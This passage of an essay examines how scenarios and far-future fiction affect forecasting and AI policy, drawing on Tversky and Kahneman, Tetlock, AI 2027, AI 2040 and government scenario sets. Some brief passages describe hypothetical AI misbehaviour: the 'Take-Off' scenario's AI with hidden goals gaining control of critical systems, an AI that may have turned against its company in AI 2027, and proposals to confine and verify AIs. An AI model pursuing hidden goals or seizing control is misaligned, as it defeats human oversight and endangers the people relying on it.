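| Forecasters | American oil consumption drops by 30 per cent: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption drops by 30 per cent: 0.36% |

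The figures are averages (geometric means). The professionals thought an invasion followed by a suspension was more than three times as likely as a suspension for any reason. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that nobody had mentioned an invasion to those who saw only the suspension, which counts against the objection that they took it to mean a suspension without an invasion.

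Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause happens than to judge how likely both are together. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a Soviet invasion of Poland has a 1 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30 per cent chance of leading the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend diplomatic relations. The chance of both is 0.3 per cent. But the forecaster has just been picturing tanks in Warsaw and an angry American president, so 30 per cent comes to mind, and the forecaster may not lower the estimate far enough.

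The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment does not show which was closer to the truth. Perhaps the forecasters who saw only the suspension did not think of an invasion, and their average estimate of 0.14 per cent was too low. In that case, the longer description helped, as a good scenario should, by reminding people of a cause they might otherwise have overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

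The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many errors of this kind disappear if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support Gigerenzer. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of students gave answers in which it was. When other students estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the mistake. The rate fell to 11 per cent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

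A reader of Orion's Arm could try the same thing with the ban on destructive uploading. They could estimate how many of 100 worlds like ours would have such a ban by 2405, and in how many of those New Zealand would also have been the first country to give uploads full rights. Both estimates may still be badly wrong, because nobody can count these worlds, but the reader can easily see that the second number can't be larger than the first.

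### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

A story may change what people expect even if it gives no convincing cause. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes asking 97 undergraduates, shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ.

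Asking some of the students to also explain the event they had imagined made no further difference. Carroll interpreted the results to mean that people judge an event more likely when it is easier to picture. If that is right, the small details that make a future history vivid could influence readers as much as the reasoning that connects its events. However, the effect was not universal, as the football records show, and both experiments concerned events only weeks or months away.

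In exercises described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent, according to Econlib (2006). The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

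Imagining detailed scenarios can inflate an expert's probabilities, and scaling them back to a total of 100 per cent would not undo the distortion. As an invented example, suppose an expert starts by giving Canada a 70 per cent chance of staying together, a 20 per cent chance of losing only Quebec, and a 10 per cent chance of breaking up completely. After imagining how Quebec might leave and how the western provinces might follow, the expert raises the last two figures to 48 and 40 per cent, which brings the total to 158. Dividing each figure by 1.58 restores the total to 100 but leaves Canada with only a 44 per cent chance of staying together, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

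Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who use many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes generally forecast better, but they did worse in this exercise, and foxes who specialised in the subject did worst of all. Hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the odder possibilities. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, more detailed scenarios made the totals worse, and scenarios of change had a stronger effect than scenarios of continuity. When Tetlock pointed out to the experts that their numbers did not add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

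The evidence on accuracy is limited because Canada did not break up, and any exercise that makes people take change more seriously will look harmful when little changes. Hardly anyone expects society to stay the same for ten thousand years. A far-future timeline may therefore improve a reader's judgement by making large changes easier to take seriously, but also damage it by making one set of changes seem much more likely than the rest.

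### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

These experiments used short descriptions and exercises, but people get many of their ideas about AI from novels and films. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he tried to explain advanced AI, more than half of his listeners immediately mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

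Yudkowsky first argues that storytellers and forecasters need different things. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct. Such an ending may be far more probable than a victory over robot warriors, but it would not be much fun to watch. Readers could try to allow for this bias, but Yudkowsky sees a deeper problem in that a story can't contain a probability distribution. He parodies a story that tries to, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. A character may be ignorant, but the storyteller has to choose one weapon and cannot write "I don't know".

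Yudkowsky then considers how an idea from fiction becomes a topic of discussion. To pick out one possibility from a million, a person needs the equivalent of about twenty facts that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Finding a possibility that deserves attention therefore takes much more work than checking it afterwards. Someone who asks whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped nearly all the work of finding one. Even if the answer is no, the conversation has been about a war between humans and machines rather than how many kinds of mind an AI might have.

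People may remember a film as if it were a historical case, even though few think it is a prophecy. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this with Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Someone had argued that Vinge did not expect brain-computer interfaces to add much to intelligence, because the most advanced traveller is not very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the traveller was fictional and that Vinge had simply decided to write him that way, perhaps for the sake of the plot.

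This is a strong argument against using a story as evidence. *Orion's Arm* can't show how archailects would treat humans, because it was written on the premise that ordinary humans survive. The argument is weaker against using a story as a source of ideas. Freeman Dyson, for example, took an idea from Stapledon's *Star Maker* but gave separate reasons for believing it.

Yudkowsky would probably reply that Dyson was unusual, and that most people who borrow an author's imagination stop using their own. He considers this the worst harm that fiction does. The effect is hard to test, because nobody knows what a reader of Orion's Arm would have imagined without it. Some might have imagined a better future on their own, while others would have imagined a future much like the present but with faster computers.

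### Experiments in which scenarios helped

Tetlock later took part in an experiment that gave a more favourable result. Between 2011 and 2013, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how Tetlock's team randomly assigned about 1,600 of its volunteers to three groups in the first year. One group had no training. Another had about 45 minutes of scenario training, which taught people to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities. The third had probability training of the same length, which taught people to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

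The team scored each forecast by squaring the differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, then adding the squares. A person who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, so low scores are better. The table shows the average scores of volunteers who worked alone on questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
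|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Over the whole year, with people in teams included, probability training worked better than scenario training, which worked better than no training. For people working alone, scenario training helped in the first week, when they had little information, but not in the middle weeks. In the second year the team kept only the probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training against common errors improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four yearly tournaments.

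Scenarios helped here but had harmed Tetlock's experts, probably in part because the training warned people against those experts' mistakes of predicting too much change and letting the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from these warnings and how much from imagining more futures.

Management researchers have studied how scenarios affect decisions as well as forecasts. In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students who worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker thought scenarios could use one bias to counter another, because a detailed story makes a neglected outcome feel more likely, which reduces overconfidence in the expected one. Philip Meissner and Torsten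 Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning made management students less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses.

In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied how experienced planners judged long-range investments. After working through a scenario, the planners came to favour investments that were useful in it and oppose those that were not. They also came to prefer more flexible investments. Flexibility is sensible when the future is uncertain, but the first finding is a warning that a planner who sees only one scenario may approve whatever happens to do well in it.

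None of these experiments used stories set centuries ahead. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so participants could soon find out how well they were doing. Readers of a far-future timeline get no such feedback, so any distortion may last as long as they remember the story.

### Kahn's defence of scenarios

Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and helped to invent scenario planning, would have said that much of this criticism misses the point. He and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that answer two kinds of question, and neither answer includes a probability. The first question is how a situation might come about, step by step. The second is what each person or government involved could do at each step to prevent it or help it along.

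Critics told Kahn that scenarios could be divorced from reality, and therefore misleading or even dangerous. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) quotes his reply that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". He wrote that analysts use scenarios to stimulate and discipline their imagination about a future that is partly unknowable. If a scenario is unrealistic, he argued, people should criticise that scenario and not the method, and it can still help a discussion by showing why something would not happen.

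Many researchers use scenarios the way Kahn describes. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. It found five main purposes: learning what people need, helping marginalised groups imagine technologies of their own, provoking ethical reflection, anticipating threats, and exploring reactions to a technology before its launch. None of these requires an estimate of how likely a story is. But Barnett and colleagues also warn that scenarios are not neutral, because whoever writes one decides which future people will discuss.

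Kahn's defence depends on how readers use a scenario. The forecasters in Istanbul were professionals, and many had used scenarios at work, but they still gave higher estimates when a scenario included an added cause. However, Tversky and Kahneman had asked them for probabilities, so they were not misusing a scenario given to them for another purpose.

In *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (2026), the journalist Mike Pearl says he told readers of his book of hypothetical scenarios not to base decisions on it, but some said it had scared them and some asked him for advice. He concludes that readers will think an author is predicting the future however clearly the author denies it. Letters to one writer are not strong evidence of this, since readers who treated the book as a game had little reason to write to him.

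*Europe 2031*, a story by eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, describes a Europe that fails to build up its own AI. Its main character, Caroline, cannot persuade Europe's leaders to act in time, and ends up bitter and dependent on a billionaire friend. Members of the European Parliament read the story, and it informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. Pearl finds the story's influence frightening because he thinks such writers choose a disaster and then invent only the steps that lead to it.

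A defender could answer that the politicians may have read *Europe 2031* as Kahn intended. Towards the end, *Europe 2031* says that the continent could still have changed course in 2026, which answers Kahn's second question. A politician who thinks the story has a 2 per cent chance of coming true might still reasonably ask what happens if foreign companies cut off Europe's access to AI. And if the warning works, the story will turn out false, so its accuracy is not a fair test of its value. But this defence also protects bad warnings. If the disaster never comes, whoever gave the warning can say that people listened, even if it was never going to happen.

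### Citrini and the stock market

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the investment-research firm Citrini Research, describes a future in which many office workers lose their jobs to AI. Pearl says it made share prices dip. If so, it is an unusually direct case of fiction about AI affecting decisions, since investors risked money on what they believed.

Investors may have sold without taking the story for a prediction. Suppose a share would be worth 100 in an ordinary future and 50 after a crisis like Citrini's. If investors think the crisis has a 2 per cent chance, the share should cost 99. If the story persuades them that the chance is 6 per cent, the price should drop to 97, even though they still think the story is very unlikely to come true. Some might sell without believing any of it, because they expect other readers to panic.

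Investors had a good reason to go from 2 to 6 per cent if the story drew their attention to a real weakness, such as how much consumer spending depends on office workers' salaries, but not if the crisis only became easier to picture, as Carter's victory did for Carroll's students. A fall in share prices would look the same in both cases. Prices also move for many reasons on any given day, so it is hard to say how much of a dip one story caused.

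### Farrell on crowded-out futures

The political scientist Henry Farrell worries less about whether readers believe a particular story than about what they stop considering. In *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he describes writing about AI as a genre, with *AI 2027* as a good example. *AI 2027* predicts a huge change in the near future with only two possible outcomes: humans control the machines, or the machines control humans. It then interprets all present events according to which outcome they make more likely. Farrell says this reverses the arrow of time, because a definite future seems to shape what comes before it.

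He regards such stories as thought experiments, which he calls "moderately disciplined guesswork". They are useful for thinking about unknowns, but he thinks they have gone "feral" by spreading from specialists to politicians and the public. People then find it harder to see how many other futures are possible, and democratic debate suffers because voters hear about only one choice.

*AI 2027* partly answers this. Its team attached numbers to the story, graded it in public and moved its dates when they were wrong. People who thought the future was fixed would have no reason to do this. Farrell's flat statement that we cannot see AI's future also looks too strong now, given how fast AI has advanced. But his complaint that such stories crowd out other futures still holds, because a story can be right about how fast AI improves and still leave out most of what governments and voters could do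 about it.

Farrell still wants people to write fiction about the future. In the same post he says he will help judge a competition, with a $5,000 prize, for short stories that imagine a democratic future. He encourages readers to enter and hopes the entries will differ from one another. The competition would be a better remedy than a single hopeful story, which could crowd out other futures as *AI 2027* does.

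### Habits that reduce the harm

Reading several contrasting stories should help, because no single one then stands for the whole future. Someone interested in Orion's Arm's ban on destructive uploading could also imagine a world where courts treat uploading as a form of assisted dying, one where insurers refuse to pay for it and it never spreads, and one where superintelligent AI arrives before any human government can decide. Variety alone is not enough, because Tetlock's experts also imagined many futures and their estimates got worse. The probabilities of the competing stories also have to add up to 100 per cent, including a generous share for futures nobody has thought of.

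Writing down an estimate before reading also helps. Suppose a reader gives a 10 per cent chance that some large country will ban a form of uploading by 2405, and after an evening with Orion's Arm the figure feels more like 25. The reader can then look for what changed it. If they learned from the story that early scanning methods would destroy the brain, which governments might well object to, some increase is justified. But if they mostly remember New Zealand's care homes for damaged uploads, the estimate should go back towards 10. Estimating the parts of a story separately helps too. In Tversky and Kahneman's health survey, asking students about age before asking about age and heart attacks together cut the error rate from 65 to 31 per cent, even when the answers were in percentages.

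If writers mark their assumptions, as Hanson did in *The Age of Em*, readers can more easily tell which conclusions to drop when an assumption fails.

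## Do people who plan for advanced AI use far-future fiction?

People who plan for advanced AI often write stories about the future, but most of these stories end by 2040. Writers who explain their methods mention research, expert advice and role-playing games. None of the best-known plans cites Orion's Arm or any other far-future timeline. Some of this work does cover uploads, rights for artificial minds and the settlement of other stars, mostly in appendices and research notes that planners keep separate from their advice to governments.

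### Scenarios for governments

British officials can test their policies against five stories in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office developed its method for an earlier set in 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, it chose five important and very uncertain questions, such as how capable AI would become, and wrote two extreme answers to each. Of the 32 possible combinations of answers, the office kept the 13 that made sense, and the experts voted for the five that would make the most varied and informative stories.

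For the 2026 set, the office split one question in two and rewrote the stories. The six questions now cover AI's capability, access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The stories go as follows:

- In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and AI replaces few workers.
- In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. This helps businesses and criminals alike.
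- In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms.
- In "Transformation Economy", AI has similar abilities but pushes people out of most tasks, and the profits largely go abroad.
- In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work from 2029. It has hidden goals that it picked up in training, and it has gained significant control over critical systems.

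The office left new British policies out of the stories so that officials could add their own. A department planning a retraining scheme, for example, could ask what the scheme would achieve in each story. It might help the few people who lose their jobs in "Slow Burn" but be almost useless in "Take-Off", where AI could also do the jobs people retrained for. The office does not estimate how likely any story is.

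Each story ends in 2030, with a short outlook to 2040. None of the six questions is about uploads or whether an AI's welfare matters. Leaving out uploads is reasonable, since human brain emulation is very unlikely by 2030. But AI may advance faster than the stories describe. In the two slower ones, AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030, which is already doubtful given its recent results in mathematics. In the fastest, AI surpasses experts in 2029, and Lifland and colleagues think this could well happen sooner.

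The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a similar set of five scenarios for European policymakers in 2025. The scenarios also look ahead to about 2030, and differ in how fast AI improves and in whether governments cooperate, compete or leave the technology to a few large companies.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND. They recommend that officials treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) much as military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for because it is plausible and would be very serious, without waiting for agreement on its probability. The review also explains that officials have made little use of forecasts because they can know that an event has a 20 per cent chance without knowing whether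 a particular decision would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to say how their estimates would differ under different policies.

None of the review's eight main recommendations mentions science fiction. Its authors call for a wider range of experts and name econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, but not novelists. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of the human authors, who checked and revised it.

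### How a small team wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* looks much more like fiction. It is a future history in the strict sense, with a chain of events, an invented company called OpenBrain and two endings. Its forecasts have been mixed but fairly good so far.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. After finishing the first ending, they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote another branch from roughly the same premises and revised it several times.

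About 25 tabletop exercises also informed *AI 2027*. In these games, each player acts as a government, company or other participant and pursues its goals. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* says this helps because the resulting stories are less likely to overlook a move that would obviously benefit someone. More than 100 people, including dozens of experts, commented on *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who had reviewed *The Age of Em* nine years earlier, then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

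The founders of Orion's Arm chose the main outcomes first and then had to explain them, while Kokotajlo's team fixed the starting point and let the first ending follow from it. The second method is better for finding out where a set of assumptions leads, but it does not test the assumptions. A team that expected AI to improve slowly could have used it and reached a very different ending. Kokotajlo's team offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which might correct for this.

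Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, say that millions of people read "AI 2027", including the American vice-president, JD Vance. The Croatian news site tportal reported that Vance said in 2025 that he had read it and it worried him (*Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*).

### AI 2040, a recommendation in the form of a story

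In July 2026 the same group published a story about what governments ought to do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a policy called Plan A and follows it year by year. Alexander wrote a smaller part of this one, and summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The main steps are:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence. They find about 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
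2. Companies publish all their AI research. Dozens of them, in several countries, catch up with the leaders.
3. In the early 2030s AI improves quickly, but only up to a limit that the two governments raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the best humans. Billions of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, work on how to make more powerful AI safe.
5. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs share their aims, they give the AIs the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

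By 2036 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" from the wealth that AI creates. The economy grows so fast that governments have to agree on limits. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, America's would have grown about nine times as much, which might start another arms race.

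The plan has a deadline for three reasons. International agreements tend to break down after a decade or two. China or America might be using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to develop AI in secret, and the team thinks it would take more than a decade for this to give either country a decisive advantage. And as chips and methods improve, a dangerous AI will eventually run on equipment that nobody can track.

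The exact date of superintelligence is less well supported. Alexander says that the final step comes soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

*AI 2040* recommends an agreement between governments that its authors do not expect, and predicts what would happen if governments made it. This prediction has the same form, "if A, then probably B", as Hanson's claim about cheap brain emulations. The authors stipulate that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while every other country acts in its own interests. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. On these estimates, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is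 about 4 to 17 per cent.

### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote its recommendation as a story partly to test it, a method the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny". Someone who proposes a policy has to write a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story has missed a chance to get more of what they want. If no such story is possible, the policy is probably a bad one.

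The team's own plan failed at first. In an early version, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers then asked what each government would do next. Both would have a strong reason to continue in secret and would expect the other to do so. A lasting agreement would therefore need a way for each side to check what was happening inside the other's data centres, and much of the technology for this did not exist. The writers added a crash programme to develop it, starting several years earlier in the plan. They also changed their advice for the present, because work on the technology would have to start long before the treaty.

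The test can also show that a policy misses the main problem. Suppose Congress makes AI companies pay for any harm their products cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using a powerful AI that may have turned against it, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law might still help in other futures, or as part of a larger plan.

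In ordinary scenario planning, people explore many futures and work out how to prepare for each, whereas in scenario scrutiny they start with a plan and look for its weak points. Passing this scrutiny is a minimum requirement for a plan. The AI Futures Project compares the requirement to asking builders for a blueprint before considering their bid.

However, the writer of the story also decides what counts as plausible. Someone who likes a policy may make other people in the story more cooperative than they would be in reality, often without noticing. Tabletop exercises help with this because a different person plays each side. A reader of *Scenario Scrutiny* also objected that leaders do not always pursue their country's interests. If Xi Jinping publicly insulted an American president, American policy might change a great deal even though neither country's interests had changed.

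Readers could ask the same questions about far-future fiction. In Mooneyham's timeline, treaties require the human side to give artificial minds equal rights. They might ask how the AIs would find out about a violation on the edge of human space, when a message from there takes 35 years to reach the centre.

### Who gets the galaxies?

The main story of *AI 2040* ends around 2040, but an epilogue and a supplement on space governance extend much further into the future. Superintelligences solve whatever philosophical problems they can and help human governments plan the settlement of space. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept this material out of the main text because it worried that describing the auctions used to allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

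In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them. Those who were wealthy before AGI can buy other people's claims with assets on Earth, so some end up permanently owning many more galaxies than others. *AI 2040* presents this inequality as a tolerable flaw in a very good outcome, since even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, disagrees. Its author would be grateful for the future in Plan A but thinks nobody should accept its permanent inequality in advance. A mind needs energy to keep running, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. That difference would depend on how much money people happened to have in the decade when AGI arrived. The post compares claims on galaxies with the vouchers that Russians received for shares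 in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within ten years a small group controlled much of the economy.

The post suggests banning people from selling their share of space, as many countries ban the sale of organs. The *AI 2040* supplement considers a milder rule, a waiting period before anyone can sell. The post also suggests leaving most of space unallocated. People could divide up everything within 1,000 light-years now, let later generations decide about the next 1,000, and so on. The first region would contain only about 1 per cent of the stars within 10,000 light-years, so an unfair start would matter much less. The supplement has a similar idea of handing out 10 per cent of resources immediately, 10 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after a millennium. A commenter pointed out that people could cheat in the later rounds by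 copying themselves. The author replied that all the copies could count as one person.

Digital minds matter more here, because a rule about copies determines who gets a share of the universe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a research note that builds on the supplement, also uses uploads in its main example. Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, promises to run copies of Earl. Earl cannot tell from a distance what Andy's computers are doing. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for more than two million years, and he will keep his side of the bargain all that time.

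Other crimes could be far worse. A remote colony might torture enormous numbers of minds, or find a way to destroy everything around it, and punishment from another galaxy would come much too late. Even if each of a million colonies had only a one in a million chance of committing such a crime, the chance that at least one would is 63 per cent.

The note therefore proposes that every ship leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". This AI would be stronger than anyone else in the colony but would enforce only a few universal rules. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves. Any ship they sent onward would have to carry a copy. Unlike Bostrom's singleton, this government would never have to catch up with the colonists, because it would travel with them.

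Forethought accepts that this would be a form of lock-in, and that a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen could be disastrous. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would stick to its few rules.

Orion's Arm illustrates that risk with GAIA, a defence system that ended up expelling most people from Earth. The story isn't evidence that a real nightwatchman would do the same, but it raises the question of what happens if one becomes more intelligent after people have given up every means of resisting it.

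### Criticisms of Plan A

Semafor wrote that Plan A reads a little like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Its reporter wondered whether the plan's promise of prosperity might persuade more people than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something inspiring.

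The fairy-tale criticism is only partly fair, because the authors acknowledge that they assume a wise American government, and they gave much more thought to why China would agree. In the story, China shares America's fears about AI and is losing the race, so it benefits from an enforced tie.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected more specifically that the story considers many possibilities but leaves out one in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The government already has some legal powers to do this. If voters became frightened of AI, presidential candidates would compete to offer the simplest and most drastic solution, and the country has taken drastic action before, when it banned alcohol. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. This is a serious problem by the plan's own standard,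 since scenario scrutiny involves checking whether anyone has missed an attractive move.

Other readers asked why people in the epilogue work out rules for space themselves when they have superintelligences to advise them. One author largely agreed that people should probably leave most such questions to AIs they trust, but said the team wanted to give concrete examples of what the answers might look like.

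Governments are unlikely to adopt the plan, but that matters less if its main purpose is to be ready when they need it. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plausible plan is available. tportal quotes Kokotajlo as saying that an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas like Plan A will already be part of public debate by then. This is a reasonable defence of writing plans early, but only if the crisis leaves enough time to act. A president who first heard of the technology for checking data centres during the panic might not have the year or two that Alexander says it would take to develop.

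### A contest, a personal history and a game

Some planning exercises are deliberately closer to fiction. Barnett and colleagues list "science fiction prototyping", in which people write stories to explore what a technology might do, as an established way to build scenarios.

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on the risks of powerful technology, ran a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes. Entrants had to imagine a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looked bright. Each team submitted a timeline with events for every year, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a list of questions, and a piece of art or other media. First prize went to *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, in which better forecasting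 and new forms of government help people cooperate.

The rules required a good outcome, so the entries aren't evidence of how likely one is. They resemble Shell's "Horizon" scenario, whose analysts started from a climate target and worked backward. The yearly timeline makes it harder to work backward carelessly. A writer who wants a peaceful 2045 has to say what happened in 2031, and may discover that the peace depends on an action nobody has a reason to take.

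Rudolf Laine, an AI researcher, wrote *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* alone and published it in three parts in early 2025. It describes a single course of events, covering AI companies, jobs, robots and politics. It resembles the early centuries of Orion's Arm in form, but covers a period short enough for Laine to see whether it comes true.

In the 2019 paper *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge compared ways of exploring the future of AI, including fiction. Avin thought role-play was neglected and especially promising, and called for realistic games that used real data and combined knowledge from several fields. Avin and several colleagues later developed *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players lead governments and AI companies while facilitators decide the results of their choices.

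A 2024 paper by the developers describes what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between players made the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them, and sudden crises could change the course of a game. These patterns partly reflect the rules and the facilitators' beliefs about AI, so they are weak evidence about real governments. But a game has an advantage over a story in which one writer controls both sides of every conflict, because players face opponents who are trying to win and may do something nobody in the room expected.

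### How far ahead each one looks

| Work | Horizon | Who is in it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | Governments, companies, workers and AIs | Test British policies |
| Centre for Future Generations | About 2030 | Governments, companies and AIs | Inform European policy |
| Sarma and colleagues | Forecasts from the next few years to 2116 | No characters | Advise officials on using forecasts |
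| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | Mainly 2025 to 2027 | An invented AI company, its rivals, governments and AIs | Predict what will happen |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | 2040, with an epilogue on settling space | Governments, companies, citizens and, later, superintelligences | Recommend a policy and test it |
| Forethought's nightwatchman note | Millions of years or more | Colonists, uploads and superintelligences | Propose a rule for settling space |
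| Worldbuilding contest | 2045 | Humans and AGI | Imagine plausible good futures |
| Laine's history | 2040 | Companies, workers, governments, AIs and robots | Describe one possible course of events |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Until AI transforms society | Players as leaders of states and companies | Let people practise decisions |

### Direct use and borrowed ideas

None of these works reports direct use of a far-future timeline, in which a planner works through its events and changes a policy as a result. The closest case is the panel on nuclear waste in New Mexico, whose members wrote their own stories.

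Borrowed words and ideas are easier to find. Alexander reports that an early draft of Plan A called its middle course between reckless speed and endless delay the "Golden Path", until "more dignified team members" removed the reference. He does not name the source, but it is probably Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, which are set many thousands of years from now. In them, the Golden Path is an emperor's plan, carried out over thousands of years, to save humanity from extinction. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog also compared Plan S, an alternative that would halt AI progress, to the "Butlerian Jihad", a war against thinking machines that takes place long before the events of the same novels.

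These borrowings show that some planners and their readers know far-future fiction well, but not that it influenced the plan. The team's arguments about speed rest on broken treaties, hidden chips and cheaper hardware, and don't depend on Herbert's fiction. The term "nightwatchman" comes from political philosophy, where Robert Nozick used it for a state that only protects people and their property.

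Scholars have also discussed the subjects of the far-future timelines without drawing on the stories. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider how humans might share a society with many kinds of digital mind, a question that Mooneyham's characters fight a war over. Some of these minds might have a claim to rights, but they could differ so much from people that present human norms would not always suit them.

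### Should planners look further ahead?

Planners have good reasons to stop after a few decades. An official can only change laws and budgets in the near future, and nobody can check advice about the year 2600. The Government Office for Science warns that outcomes become much more uncertain even between 2030 and 2040. Planners who look further ahead can also lose their audience, as the *AI 2040* team feared when it moved its discussion of galaxies to the end.

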